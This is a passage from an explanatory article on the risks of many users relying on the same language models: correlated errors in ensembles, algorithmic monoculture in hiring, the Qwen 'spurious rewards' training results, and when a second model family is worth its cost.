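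The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, a Qwen3 model, 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Kohli also controlled for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although items that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models.

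*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

A system that chooses among models' answers can't be right when every answer is wrong. In a larger test, all 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A forecast based on the correlations between pairs of models underestimated the share of problems that all the models would fail, at 2.1% to 2.3%.

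The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the correlation between every pair's errors is zero. If the three are fully independent, they are all wrong 12.5% of the time. If the number of wrong models is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely, they are all wrong 25% of the time. If the number is always even, again with each combination equally likely, they are never all wrong.

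A model's family isn't a reliable guide to choosing a second opinion either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. The most useful combinations paired a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that gave verdicts more often. The experiment tested only six arrangements, so these results may not generalize.

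### When a better shared tool leaves everyone worse off

Relying on the same tool can also do harm when the tool works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can both do worse by adopting a more accurate algorithm, even though adopting it is the best choice for each firm.

In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates and takes the highest-ranked one still available. A firm can use its own staff, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

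Suppose there are three candidates, and only one is outstanding. Staff rank that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The example uses a standard model of noisy rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm.) These are a firm's chances of hiring the outstanding candidate:

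| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it and each ends up with a 43.7% chance, although each would have had a 44.2% chance if both had relied on their staff.

Sharing a ranking hurts the firm that hires second. If the ranking wrongly puts a weaker candidate first, the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking, whereas its own staff might have corrected the error. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm alone, because it would then compete with a firm that is better at taking the best candidate.

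The loss in this example is only half a percentage point, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. The mechanism also requires firms to compete for the same people or opportunities. Two companies that use Qwen to summarise their own customer calls don't affect each other in this way.

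Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Firms found the best applicants least often when they all used the same model. They did best when they used recent models from different companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Accuracy can therefore matter more than maximizing diversity.

When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. However, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In the simulation, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one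 they preferred when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

### What research on a single family can miss

Many researchers train models to solve maths problems by having a program check each answer and reward the correct ones. Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that one Qwen model improved even when the rewards were meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with meaningless rewards improved little or got worse.

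A researcher who tested a useless training method only on this Qwen model could therefore conclude that the method worked. The risk is considerable because about half of recent papers that rely on a single open-weight family use Qwen.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and attributed the improvement to test problems in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that the training leads the model to retrieve memorised answers.

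Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how much each training step can change a model, may reinforce habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in computer code, even if the rewards are random. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models of any family can improve under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format, so an unsuitable format can make the untrained model look worse than it is and exaggerate the gain from training.

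A model's family doesn't fully predict the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made by training the same model further, gained very little. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two stages of one OLMo 2 model, the later one trained on another 5 billion tokens. Both received the same stored answers and random rewards, but their results differed.

Repeating the main experiment on a second family, such as Llama or OLMo, is still an easy check that can expose a method that works only on Qwen. Comparing the results with those from random rewards can reveal the problem without a second family. Researchers still need new test questions with either check, because several families may have trained on the same old ones.

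### What sameness is good for

Using the same models lets people pool their efforts. The Air Force workshop noted that identical systems are easier to manage and that staff who change jobs need less training. Similarly, users of a popular model get tested runtimes, ready-made compressed copies and fine-tuning instructions. When researchers work on the same model, differences in their results are more likely to come from their methods. Several teams could investigate the strange result with random rewards directly because they all had access to the same Qwen weights.

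Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is also easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision than when it results from many algorithms interacting. They add that a single system can combine several algorithms and do at least as well as separate firms using one each, though they doubt that this is always practical. Kohli's results suggest that combining current language models would often add little.

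The extra scrutiny can offset some of the danger of concentration. Suppose ten families divide the available maintenance between them, and this raises each family's yearly risk from 5% to 10%. The expected loss among 1,000 hosts doubles from 50 to 100, but the chance of losing at least half of them is only about 0.16%, compared with 5% for one well-maintained family. With diversity, more hosts would then be lost in most years, but a disaster would be much less likely.

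### When a second family is worth the cost

A second family is most useful as a tested replacement, in case a company discovers a serious flaw in its current model or the developer stops releasing corrections. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, and having no usable model would cost the company $1 million. If the risks are independent, a replacement reduces the chance of having no usable model to 0.25% and is worth up to $47,500 a year. If both models depend on the runtime in the earlier example, the chance falls only to 2.1%, and the replacement is worth about $29,000 a year. Testing it and adapting prompts to it could easily cost a small company more than that.

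If a flaw in either model could expose customers' data, running both all the time raises the chance of at least one such flaw from 5% to 9.75%. The company would be safer keeping the second model switched off, or giving each model access only to the data it needs.

A second model family adds little as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A company can test for this by running both models on past cases with known answers. Suppose its current model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Another model that fails on 80 of those 100 could correct at most 20 of the errors, while one that fails on only 30 could correct up to 70. The model that fails on 30 might be the better checker even if it is less accurate overall or comes from the same family as the current model.
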